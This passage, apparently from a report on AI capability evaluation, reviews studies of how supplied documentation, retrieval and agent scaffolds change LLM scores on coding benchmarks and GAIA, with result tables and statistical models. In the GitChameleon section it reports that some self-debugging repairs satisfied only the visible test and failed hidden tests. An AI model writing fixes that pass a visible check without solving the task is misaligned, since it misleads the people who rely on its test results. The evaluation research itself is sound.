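*When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, covering 1,017 functions from four Python libraries. Polars and GeoPandas handle tables of data, Ibis provides one interface to many databases, and Ivy does the same for machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch. Fewer than 100,000 Python files on GitHub import each library, compared with more than 5 million for the pandas library.

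Each task gives the model a few lines of code and the output that the missing line should produce. The task for the function ivy.add looks like this:

```
import ivy
x = ivy.array([1, 2, 3])
y = ivy.array([4, 5, 6])
# the model writes this line
# expected output: ivy.array([5, 7, 9])
```

The prompt doesn't mention addition, so the model has to infer it from the numbers and then write Ivy's name for it. An answer passes if running it gives the expected output.

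Chen and colleagues compared three conditions. The model received no documentation, the five best matches from a search of the library's pages, or only the page for the correct function. The search used BM25, a formula that scores a page d against a query q by the words they share:

score(q, d) = Σ over words t in q of IDF(t) · f(t, d)(k + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k(1 − b + b|d|/L) ].

Here f(t, d) is the number of times the word t appears on page d, |d| is the page's length, L is the average page length, and k and b are constants. IDF(t) is larger for words that appear on fewer pages. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score, and long pages score somewhat lower. In the example, "ivy" adds almost nothing to the score because it appears on every page. A page that contains the same numbers and variable names scores highly. BM25 matches exact words and ignores their meaning.

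The table shows the share of tasks solved.

| Model and library | No documentation | Five best matches | Correct page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Ibis | 23.0% | 67.0% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, Ibis | 27.6% | 62.7% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Ibis | 21.8% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, Ibis | 4.8% | 44.8% | 61.5% |
| Average of the four, Ibis | 19.3% | 57.0% | 74.2% |
| Average of the four, pandas | 56.3% | 80.0% | 91.0% |

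Across the four uncommon libraries, the five retrieved pages raised the average score by 83% to 220% in relative terms. The relative gain was largest for Polars, from 18.5% to 59.1%, and smallest for Ivy, from 41.4% to about 76%. Relative gains depend heavily on the starting score. On Ibis, DeepSeek-Coder's score rose by 825% and Qwen 32B's by 191%, although Qwen 32B gained more percentage points (44 against 40). Documentation also helped with pandas, which the models already knew fairly well.

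### Why some tasks still failed

Qwen 32B failed 33.0% of the Ibis tasks when given five retrieved pages and 12.4% when given only the correct page. About 20.6 points of its failures therefore came from how the scaffold delivered the information. DeepSeek-Coder failed 55.2% with five retrieved pages, but only 16.7 points came from delivery and 38.5 points remained with the correct page, so a better search engine would help Qwen, the stronger model, more.

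The delivery failures had two causes. Either BM25 missed the right page, or the model received it but chose a function from another page. In one Polars task, the search returned the page for "starts_with" along with four others, and Qwen 32B used "ends_with". The model solved the task when it had only the correct page.

Chen and colleagues attribute failures on 11.8% of all tasks for Qwen 32B, and 13.9% for DeepSeek-Coder, to missed retrieval. The model solved these tasks only when it was given the correct page by itself. But a wrong choice among five pages can produce the same pattern, as the "starts_with" task shows, so these figures probably include both problems. When the right page was among the five and the model still failed, the most common cause was choosing the wrong function.

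The remaining failures came from misusing the right function. DeepSeek-Coder added an argument that a task didn't require. None of the models could correctly call a Polars function with eight parameters, and Qwen 32B set the wrong parameter even though the example on the documentation page used the right one.

### Answers printed on the reference page

Chen and colleagues made each task by removing one line from an example on a function's reference page. In the main experiments, they left the complete example on the page. The page for ivy.add therefore contained the three lines in the prompt, followed by the missing line. A model could solve the task by finding the matching code and copying the next line.

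They did this deliberately, to estimate the most that documentation could add, but it inflates the results in two ways. The page contains the answer, and BM25 finds the page easily because the query is copied from it. When the researchers deleted the examples from all the pages, each search method ranked the right page in its top five for at most a third of the tasks. Qwen 32B's scores across the libraries fell from 66–82% to 22–39%. When the model received only the correct page, its scores fell much less, from 79–90% to 56–84%. Much of the examples' value in the main experiments therefore came from helping the search find the right page.

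Another test on Polars replaced the code in the prompt with plain-English requests, and BM25 found the right page for only 31% of tasks. Even so, the average score rose from 21.4% to 42.7%, though the pages still contained the answers.

Only one of the experiments removed the leak while keeping examples on the page. It used 133 Ivy functions whose pages had more than one example, so the model could see a different example from the one the task was based on. The model always received the correct page. This experiment also included a reasoning model, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

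| Model | No documentation | Full page | Page without examples | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 55.6% | 83.5% | 84.2% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43.6% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 40.6% | 69.2% | 79.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 44.4% | 66.2% | 78.2% | 62.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 57.9% | 85.0% | 83.5% | 74.4% |

Documentation still helped every model considerably. The first four rose from 41–56% to 66–83%, and none of them could have copied the answer. Even without examples, the description and parameter list raised their average from 46% to 81%. This is the best evidence in the study that models learned something from the documentation, although the page also showed which function to use. Ivy's functions resemble PyTorch's, so a model given the name could probably guess much of the rest.

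Deleting the examples, which badly hurt scores in the main experiments, improved four of the five scores here. The effect is clear only for the two weakest models, which solved 14 and 16 more tasks. Qwen 32B solved one more and the reasoning model two fewer. Copying from the examples had helped models in the main experiments, but Chen and colleagues found that here they often copied a usage pattern that didn't fit the task. In one case, the page's example used the setting "VALID", the task needed "SAME", and Qwen 32B wrote "VALID". After the researchers added four more examples, two with each setting, it answered correctly.

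### Which parts of a page help

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, built from functions that a particular model can't use. They compared library versions from before and after December 2023 to find new or changed functions, and generated tasks that require them. They kept a task only if the model failed it three times without documentation and a stronger model solved it with documentation. This left 1,670 tasks for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. On a sample of 348, the model solved 0.3% in a further attempt without documentation, so luck explains almost none of the gains below.

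| Information about the function | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Explanation of how it works | 3.2% |
| Name and parameters | 43.0% |
| Source code | 50.0% |
| Usage examples | 67.2% |
| Usage examples, name and parameters | 69.5% |
| All of the above | 71.4% |
| All of the above, found by search | 51.0% |

An explanation alone barely helped, presumably because it might not include the name the model has to write. Examples helped most, which seems to contradict the Ivy result. One likely reason for the difference is that these functions were new to the model, whereas Ivy's resembled familiar ones. Leakage may also have contributed, since the same examples were available when Liu and colleagues generated and filtered the tasks. With new examples, scores fell but the main pattern held.

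Adding the parameter list to the examples raised the score from 61.2% to 71.4% for functions that had changed, but only from 68.5% to 69.1% for new ones. Blender's renamed settings are a similar case, since a model that learned the old names needs to be shown that they have changed.

The model again scored about 20 points lower when it had to search for documentation, and missed pages don't fully explain the drop. On 960 tasks where the search found the right function, the model still scored 6.4 points lower than when it received only that function's information. Fine-tuning on tasks about other functions helped the model use the documentation it was given. It raised the score on the sample from 71.3% to as much as 85.3% with full documentation, while the score without documentation stayed below 3%. An evaluator who supplies documentation but doesn't fine-tune may therefore still miss part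 of the elicitation gap.

### Documentation that lowers the score

Retrieved documentation can also make a model worse at something it already does well. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) introduced CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 tasks that each require one call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. The paper classes a function as rare if it appears at most 10 times in a large public collection of code, and as common if it appears more than 100 times. A call counts as valid if it names the right function and its arguments fit, whether or not it achieves the user's goal.

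The table shows GPT-4o's share of valid calls. The search returned one page per task and was designed to return the right page only half the time.

| Condition | Rare | Medium | Common | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 38.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% | 66.4% |
| One page for every task | 47.9% | 53.3% | 54.6% | 51.5% |
| One page only when needed | 55.4% | 82.0% | 94.2% | 74.6% |

Always supplying a page raised the score on rare functions by 9 points and lowered it on common ones by 39. All three groups scored close to 50%, about what a model would score if it followed whichever page it received. GPT-4o apparently followed wrong pages even when it could have answered correctly without them.

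The last row uses a simple rule. The model first writes a call without help, and the scaffold retrieves a page only if

the function is not in the index, or min over i of p_i < 0.8,

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of the function's name. GPT-4o met this condition for 3.4% of common functions and 50.6% of rare ones. The rule removed the harm and improved the results for rare functions as well.

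The harm from documentation depends on how often the search returns the wrong page. StarCoder2-3B, a smaller model, had to receive the right page more than 80% of the time before documentation stopped lowering its score on common functions. When it always received the right page, the function's name and argument list alone raised its overall score from 41.8% to 86.8%. The full page, about 13 times as long, raised it only to 88.8%. Examples added little because the benchmark checks only the form of the call.

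### Documentation compared with test feedback

Some errors occur because a model has learned several versions of a library and uses the wrong one. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) presents 328 problems about changes in 26 Python libraries, each specifying a version. One problem requires a plot made with Seaborn 0.13.0, and GPT-4o mini used an argument that this version had already replaced with two others. The paper compared a single attempt with two kinds of help. The model either received three retrieved pages or, in self-debugging, received the error from a visible test and revised its program. The paper scored the programs with hidden tests.

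| Model | One attempt | Retrieved pages | Self-debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2% | 48.8% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.8% | 37.8% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 52.1% | 64.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |

Self-debugging did better for every model, but the comparison is uneven because the search found only about half of the relevant pages and self-debugging included an extra attempt.

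The extra attempt probably explains only a small part of the difference. Misra and colleagues also ran these four GPT models ten times each with random sampling, and the scores varied by 1.1 to 1.4 points between runs. If these figures are standard deviations, the variance formula from the previous section implies that one fresh attempt at each failed problem would solve about 17 of the 328 problems, adding 5 points. Self-debugging raised these models' scores by 22 points on average. Verma found no measurable benefit from test output on ordinary Python problems.

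A likely reason for the difference is that the feedback here contained the missing fact. The published error message for the Seaborn problem included an instruction not to use the old argument and the names of the two that replace it. The message came from an assertion in a test, so the benchmark's code revealed the answer. If many visible tests contain such messages, self-debugging here partly amounts to giving the model exactly the documentation it needs. Some repairs also satisfied only the visible test. GPT-4.1 initially passed the visible and hidden tests at similar rates (49.1% and 48.5%), but after self-debugging the rates were 76.8% and 63.4%.

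Two low scores look more like problems with the scaffold than with the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 8.5% of problems with one retrieved page and 49.4% with three, and two extra pages are unlikely to explain so large a difference. GPT-4o solved 23.9% as an agent that could search the web with DuckDuckGo but not run code, about half its score with no tools. The agent software may have caused the loss, since GPT-4o reached 50.0% with another search tool and the ability to run code.

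### Agents that search for themselves

Most current coding agents can choose whether to open documentation. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang et al., 2026) recorded how agents used 15 established libraries when they had a folder containing each library's source code and documentation but no internet access. When a short prompt asked GPT-5.6 Luna to use the library and write little code, the model never opened the folder in 24% of trials. Those trials all involved well-known libraries, and in 92% of them the program still imported the library from memory.

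When a more detailed prompt told the agent to read the documentation before writing code, the share of trials in which it did so rose from 13% to 100%. Its programs became simpler, but it passed slightly fewer tests (84.5%, down from 85.9%). Tests of correctness alone couldn't detect the documentation's benefit, because Orlanski and colleagues had made sure that every problem was solvable without the library. Agents with no library passed about as many tests as those that had one.

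How well an agent searches also depends on its reasoning setting. At the lowest setting, Luna read 2 library files per trial and passed 51.4% of tests, compared with 15 files and 84.5% at the highest. Luna also took about three times as many steps at the highest setting, so the improvement can't be attributed to reading alone. In one low-effort trial, Luna searched a text-search library for its word-stemming feature but kept only the first 100 lines of results, which didn't include it. Luna concluded that the feature didn't exist and scored zero, while all six attempts at higher settings found it and scored at least 79.

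Agents mostly searched for function names they already expected to find, and only 16% to 20% of search terms shared a word with the task. Such searches work for checking a half-remembered pandas function but would probably work much less well for a library the model had never seen. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) tested a similar case, in which an agent learns an unfamiliar programming language from its official documentation. When the agent could not run code, its accuracy fell to 53.55%, barely above that of a simpler system that retrieved pages repeatedly.

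Agents seem to rarely open reference pages in everyday work. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found that API references made up 1.3% of the agents' interactions with documentation. Most of the rest involved instructions written for agents and the agents' own notes. Only 7.5% of the interactions followed a failure. The study counted only files stored with the project, so it missed any reference pages that agents read online.

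### Whether an evaluator should supply documentation

Testing without documentation is a reasonable way to measure what a model remembers. But it gives a poor estimate of Cap(m, b, U) for almost any real user, including an attacker, because the documentation is public and pasting a page into a prompt takes no skill. On Ibis, leaving it out would make Qwen 32B appear able to do less than a quarter of the tasks.

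However, the supplied pages must not contain the answers to the test, or the score stops being a lower bound. Using different examples, as Chen and colleagues did in one test, is better than deleting them all, because real documentation has examples and real tasks sometimes match them closely. The page then looks as it would to a user but doesn't contain the missing line. An evaluator could also write new tasks after collecting the pages, then check whether any page answers them.

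Private libraries are harder to judge, because an outsider may have neither the documentation nor any public code that uses them. Even insiders may need more than the documentation. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) found that models often misused private functions even when given the correct specifications, and that training on generated examples of the library helped. *Learning from Execution* (2026) notes that documentation lists the available functions but not all the constraints on using them. Its system turns execution feedback into written guidelines for later tasks. A company's developers could build up such guidelines over time, so an evaluation of what those developers could achieve should take the guidelines into account.

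How documentation reaches the model matters as much as whether it does. Giving the model the correct page represents a user who already knows which function to use, while having it search represents a user who doesn't. Comparing the two shows how much the score drops when the pages come from a search, and a third run without documentation shows whether the pages lower the score. GPT-4o scores 54.6% on common cloud functions with retrieved documentation and 93.7% without it. Because a user can turn retrieval off, the lower score is a poor measure of the model's capability.

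## Three scaffolds and five models on general-assistant questions

Most of the experiments so far added one kind of help to a model writing code, whereas Starace compared three complete scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in one scaffold and 84% in another, the 28-point difference mentioned in the first section. These two scaffolds gave the model different tools as well as organising the work differently, and the 84% excludes runs that a software error cut short.

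GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In one example from Inspect Evals' *GAIA* (the documentation for the version Starace used), the model has to find a 2022 paper on AI regulation with a figure whose three axes have a word at each end. It must then say which of those words describes a type of society in a certain 2016 article.

Starace used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 from Level 2. Five models attempted every question three times in each of the three scaffolds, for a planned total of 6,255 runs. Starace preregistered the study, publicly recording the predictions and planned analysis before collecting data.

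### How each scaffold organises the work

The ReAct scaffold is the loop described in the first section. On the example question, the model might search for the paper, open it, read the figure and then look for the article, choosing each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

The planner-actor-rater scaffold, loosely modelled on an agent built by METR, divides the work among three roles. The planner reads the question and any earlier attempts and writes a short list of next steps, but it isn't allowed to use tools or give an answer. The actor follows the list, uses the tools and submits an answer. The rater judges whether the answer looks correct and has the required format. If not, the rater gives a reason, the planner revises the list and the actor tries again. The rater's prompt doesn't contain the reference answer, so a user could run the same check.

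In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model first writes a detailed plan without using tools. It then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and carries it out. No later step revises the plan or reviews the answer.

Starace made four predictions:

1. At least one model would show a gap of 10 points or more between its best and worst scaffolds at Level 1.
2. The three flagship models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) would show smaller gaps than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
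3. The planner-actor-rater scaffold would beat ReAct at Level 2 but not at Level 1.
4. The planner-then-executor scaffold would do best on questions with attached files.

### The 28 points and the provider error

The table shows accuracy at Level 2. The first four columns of figures leave out runs that ended because of an error on Anthropic's side, and the last column counts those runs as wrong answers.

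| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner then executor | Gap between best and worst | Gap with errors counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26.2 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22.1 | 9.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 27.9 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 5.8 | 5.8 |

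The gap between GPT-5.5's best and worst scores may be mostly chance. Even if all three scaffolds were equally good, random variation would produce some gap, and Starace's confidence intervals imply that it would average about 4 points for GPT-5.5. No two of the model's scaffolds differed significantly.

The first prediction held, because Haiku's gap at Level 1 was at least 23 points however Starace treated the errors. To test the fourth, Starace checked whether the planner-then-executor scaffold's lead over ReAct was larger on questions that came with documents than on the rest. That prediction failed, although only 16 questions came with documents. At Level 2, Gemini and GPT-5.5 answered all the document questions correctly with ReAct, so the prediction could not have held for them.

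The error arose when Anthropic's tool for fetching web pages returned an error code that the company's Python library didn't recognise. It ended 314 runs, all by Claude models in the planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds. The ReAct runs used a different browser and never triggered it. Starace calls the data without these 314 runs the "robust slice". Counting the 314 runs as wrong lowers Opus's planner-actor-rater score at Level 2 from 84% to 70% and halves the gap to 14 points.

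The effect of the scaffold on Opus probably lies between 14 and 28 points. Counting the 43 runs with the error as wrong assumes that all of them would have failed without it. Dropping them assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others. That is probably too generous, because the error tended to occur in long runs, after the scaffold had removed older material from a full context, and long runs are more common on hard questions. If half of the 43 had succeeded, the score would be 78% and the gap 22 points. None of Opus's first attempts had the error, so comparing only first attempts in the existing logs could narrow the range while still covering every question.

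### Different tools in the ReAct runs

The preregistration specified the same tools for all three scaffolds, but Starace ran ReAct as it came with the benchmark software, with a command line, Python and a web browser that the model operated step by step. The other two scaffolds replaced the browser with a web search tool and added a text editor. This difference matters on GAIA, whose tasks Inspect Evals describes as mostly web browsing. Starace acknowledges that every comparison with ReAct measures the combined effect of the loop and the tools.

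Only the planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor scaffolds had identical tools. For Opus at Level 2, their scores differed by 1.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.5 to +6.6. With the errors counted as wrong, the difference was 4.3 points and still not significant.

Opus therefore gained almost nothing from having a rater and being able to revise its plan. Both scaffolds beat ReAct by about 27 points, so the cause is presumably something they share, such as the search tool, the written plan or the wording of their prompts. The experiment can't separate these, and it lacks a control that gives ReAct the search tool and text editor. Running that control for Opus at Level 2 would take 258 runs, the same number as the original ReAct test, which cost about $82.

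Better tools can't fully explain the results for every model. Haiku scored 7 points lower in the planner-then-executor scaffold than with ReAct, despite having the search tool. By default, the ReAct scaffold also stops after 100 messages, or roughly 50 tool calls. Haiku averaged 30 calls per run at Level 2 and may sometimes have reached the limit, but Opus averaged only 13.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found much smaller effects on safety benchmarks. The study, also preregistered, tested six models in four configurations. ReAct and a multi-agent scaffold each changed the share of safe answers by less than one percentage point. A third scaffold, which split the task into parts and delegated them, lowered that share by 7.3 points, but Gringras attributes 40% to 89% of the loss to the scaffold disrupting the test's format. Safety benchmarks typically use multiple-choice questions,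 which a model can answer without looking anything up. If scaffolds matter mainly because they give models access to information, they should have little effect on such questions, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

### Model family or hidden reasoning

The third prediction came true only for the Claude models. With the errors left out, the planner-actor-rater scaffold beat ReAct at Level 2 by 19 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus. It led by only 6 points for Gemini and 2 for GPT-5.5, and both leads could be due to chance. At Level 1, only Sonnet clearly benefited. Starace concludes that the benefit depends on a model's family, not its capability.

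The search tool is another possible explanation. According to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*, it uses the search engine built into each provider's service. All five models had the same browser with ReAct, but in the other scaffolds the Claude models used Anthropic's search, Gemini used Google's and GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's. If switching from the shared browser to Anthropic's search greatly improved results, the improvement would look like a difference between model families.

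The models may also have differed in how much they reasoned before acting. Starace had planned to use reasoning mode, but its cost was unpredictable in pilot runs, so the main experiment left the setting blank. The paper treats this as turning reasoning off for every model. But UK AISI's *Reasoning*, a page in the same software's documentation, indicates that each provider then applies its own default. The default for GPT-5.5 is medium, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* page confirms. The default for Gemini 3.1 Pro is high, according to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, and UK AISI adds that this model's reasoning can't be disabled. AWS's *Adaptive thinking* states that Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran without reasoning unless a request enabled it. The default for Opus 4.7 is less clear.

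Starace's token counts suggest that Gemini was reasoning. Gemini's ReAct runs used between 5,000 and 6,000 tokens on average that were not input, output or cached text. Starace attributes these to Google's search tool, but the ReAct runs didn't have that tool, so hidden reasoning is a more likely source.

If Gemini and GPT-5.5 were already planning silently before each step, a separate planner would have helped them less. The pattern that Starace attributes to model family could then be due to whether a model reasoned. Rerunning the experiment with reasoning set explicitly for every model would test this and show how much of Opus's gap remains at the settings people normally use for hard questions.

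### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

Starace's second prediction reflects a common hope among evaluators. If better models need less help from their scaffolds, the elicitation gap will shrink and an ordinary scaffold will eventually be good enough.

With the errors left out, the Claude models' Level 1 results fit the prediction, with a gap of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest. With the errors counted as wrong, Sonnet had the smallest gap at both levels. Starace concludes that the elicitation gap "is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve."

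That conclusion depends heavily on ReAct having different tools from the other two scaffolds. The next table compares the gap across all three scaffolds with the difference between the two that had the same tools. A positive difference means the planner-actor-rater scaffold scored higher. All figures are in points and exclude the runs that ended in the provider error.

| Model | Level 1: all three | Level 1: same tools | Level 2: all three | Level 2: same tools |
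|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | +25.0 | 26.2 | +26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | −0.5 | 22.1 | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | −2.9 | 27.9 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | −1.3 | 16.7 | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | −0.6 | 5.8 | −4.3 |

With the same tools, Haiku, the weakest Claude model, had scores that depended strongly on the scaffold at both levels, while the scores of the two stronger Claude models hardly changed. This is close to what Starace predicted. The main exception is Gemini, a flagship model whose two scores differed by 11 points at Level 2. But the evidence for the prediction comes almost entirely from Haiku, and the comparison covers only two of many possible scaffolds.

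Haiku may have done badly in the planner-then-executor scaffold because nothing there checks its answer. GAIA's scorer compares the submitted text with a reference answer, so it fails a correct answer that sits inside a sentence of explanation. The rater, which this scaffold lacks, can send such an answer back. Sonnet and Opus may have followed the format more reliably, in which case part of Haiku's gap comes from a fault in how the test collects answers. Reading a sample of the failed runs would show whether this happened.

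Starace offers two explanations for Opus's large gap at Level 2. A more capable model may lose more when a poor scaffold leaves its abilities unused. Alternatively, the Level 1 questions may be so easy for Opus that it has little room to improve there, which would hide a gap that exists on harder questions. A third possibility is that Opus needed the web more often at Level 2, so the change of search tool mattered more.

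Memorised answers could also have made the gaps at Level 1 look smaller, because the answers to these questions are public and a model that learned them in training could repeat them in any scaffold. Starace argues that memorisation can't dominate, because scores still varied by scaffold at Level 1. That is reasonable for Haiku, but Opus scored between 81% and 84% in all three scaffolds with the errors left out, as it might if it had memorised many answers. Starace had planned to use GAIA's test set, whose answers are not public, but did not.

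### When two models change places

If a scaffold added the same number of points to every model, evaluators could correct for it, and any one scaffold would rank the models correctly. Statisticians call it an interaction when the scaffold's effect depends on the model. Gemini and GPT-5.5, which the provider error did not affect, show an interaction at Level 2 in the two scaffolds with matching sets of tools.

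| | Planner-actor-rater | Planner then executor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 77.9% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.2% | 86.0% |

GPT-5.5 leads by 2.7 points in the first column, and Gemini leads by 3.9 in the second. An evaluator who used only one scaffold would rank the models one way or the other without knowing that the order could change. The size of the interaction is the difference between the two models' gains:

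(86.0 − 75.2) − (82.2 − 77.9) = 10.8 − 4.3 = 6.5 points.

This reversal could be chance. GPT-5.5 leads by 7 correct runs out of 258 in the first column, and Gemini leads by 10 in the second. Based on the published confidence intervals, an interaction this large would arise by chance roughly 15% of the time. But moving from the planner-actor-rater scaffold to the planner-then-executor one raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 26, and neither change is plausibly chance. Gemini scores higher than Haiku in both scaffolds, but its lead grows from 25 points to 62.

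To test for interaction across all five models, Starace used a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the chance of a correct answer while allowing some questions to be harder than others:

log[ p / (1 − p) ] = β₀ + scaffold + model + level + (scaffold × model) + u_q.

Here p is the chance that a run succeeds, and u_q adjusts for the difficulty of question q. The term in brackets lets the effect of each scaffold differ between models. Starace fitted the equation with and without that term and compared how well each version fit the results. The term adds eight parameters, so the test statistic would average about 8 if there were no interaction. It was 83 with the provider errors counted as wrong and 122 with them left out.

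The equation adjusts for a question's difficulty but otherwise counts a model's three attempts at it in the same scaffold as independent evidence. A model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again, so the result looks more certain than it is. But even if the three attempts were identical, the smaller statistic would be about 28, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

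The scaffolds affected the five models differently, but the test doesn't establish why, because the ReAct runs it includes used different tools. It also doesn't establish that stronger models depend more on the scaffold. With the errors counted as wrong, only two of the eight interaction terms differ clearly from zero. They indicate that replacing ReAct with the planner-then-executor scaffold helped Gemini more than it helped Opus, and helped Haiku less.

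Starace cites a study by Franck Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which changing the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but mostly preserved the ranking of the agents. A large lead of one model over another will probably remain when the scaffold changes, but a lead of 3 or 4 points may not.

### Tool calls, recovery and cost

Averaged over the five models at Level 2, ReAct made 22.0 tool calls per run, compared with 8.8 for planner-actor-rater and 6.4 for planner then executor. It also took the longest, at 151 seconds compared with 115 and 93 respectively. These differences may be due more to the browser than to the loop, because a model that operates a browser needs a separate call for each page it opens or link it follows, whereas one search request can return material from several pages.

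Starace also reports that the two scaffolds with planners recovered more often from errors. The recovery rate is the share of runs ending in a correct answer, among those with at least one failed tool call. At Level 2, it averaged 38% for ReAct, 57% for planner-actor-rater and 51% for planner then executor. But the 57% is an average across four models, including a 100% rate for Haiku that comes from a single run. Without Haiku, the average is 43%. GPT-5.5 recovered about as often with planner-actor-rater as with ReAct (66% against 65%), and Opus had a rate of 29% with both. Both models did better with planner then executor, at 75% for GPT-5.5 and 59% for Opus, although the Opus figure is based on only 17 runs.

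The cost per correct answer is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful runs. The table gives it in dollars for Level 2, with the provider errors counted as wrong.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
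| GPT-5.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

Gemini with the planner-then-executor scaffold was the cheapest and most accurate combination. It gave 43 more correct answers than Gemini with ReAct and cost $37 less in total. The costs are estimated from token counts and published prices. UK AISI notes that most providers charge separately for web search, so the two scaffolds that used it probably cost more than the table shows.

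Starace warns that an evaluator who picks a poor scaffold measures less capability and pays more. That was true for Gemini, but Opus was cheapest with ReAct, its least accurate scaffold at Level 2. The planner-actor-rater scaffold gave Opus 36 more correct answers for an extra $73, or about $2 each. For the same money, an evaluator could have run ReAct almost twice on every question, but a user would then have had to choose between the two answers.

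## Coding-agent leaderboards and the attempt to separate model from scaffold

Starace ran every model in every scaffold, but public leaderboards for coding agents let each team choose both, and nobody tests most of the possible pairs. An agent can therefore rank first because of its model, its scaffold or an unusually good match between them. Researchers have tried to separate these effects statistically, and their estimates differ widely.

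### What the two main benchmarks ask of an agent

Terminal-Bench evaluates agents on command-line tasks, such as compiling a program or setting up a server. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated workspace, a test script and a reference solution, according to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). The agent succeeds if the workspace passes the tests after the agent finishes. Entries on the official leaderboard for version 2.0 must include five trials of each task and keep the original limits on time and memory, but they can use any scaffold.

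In SWE-bench, the agent receives a copy of a software project and a report of a problem with it, and must change the code so that the project's tests pass. The most widely used version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 problems from 12 Python projects. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026) points out that 46% of the problems come from one project, the web framework Django.

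The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists the scaffold, but people often leave it out when they quote a score. The blogger msukhareva describes a comparison in which Moonshot reported the score of its Kimi K3 model in its own scaffold, but competing models' best scores across several scaffolds. Even when the scaffold is named, the result may not be reproducible. A scaffold called ForgeCode achieved 81.8% with Claude Opus 4.6, but *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) could not reproduce that score with the public code.

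Many of the score gaps on the leaderboard are also too small to interpret. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has only 89 tasks, and a LessWrong post, *Terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, found that chance could explain 24 of the 25 gaps between neighbouring entries. *Benchmarks as Software* found faults in 28 of the tasks. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking.

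### An equation for two effects

*How good is your harness?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, used a statistical method to separate the effects of models and scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores. It found that choosing the best scaffold raises scores about as much as choosing the best model, and that some scaffolds work better with some models than with others.

The simplest way to make such a division is to assume that the two effects add up. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, did this for eight models on 54 benchmarks. Their model can be written as

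y = μ + α_m + β_s + u_b + ε,

where y is the score of model m in scaffold s on benchmark b. The overall average is μ, α_m is the model's effect, β_s is the scaffold's effect, u_b adjusts for the benchmark's difficulty, and ε is whatever remains. On a single benchmark, u_b drops out.

The equation can fill gaps in a leaderboard as long as the tested pairs connect. Suppose three teams have submitted four results:

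| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | not tested |
| Model C | not tested | 68% |

Model C is 13 points ahead of model B. But model A scored 10 points higher in scaffold 2 than in scaffold 1, so the equation attributes 10 of the 13 points to the scaffold and 3 to the model. It predicts that model B would score 65% in scaffold 2. In this example, the best scaffold adds 10 points more than the worst, and the best model adds 8 points more than the worst.

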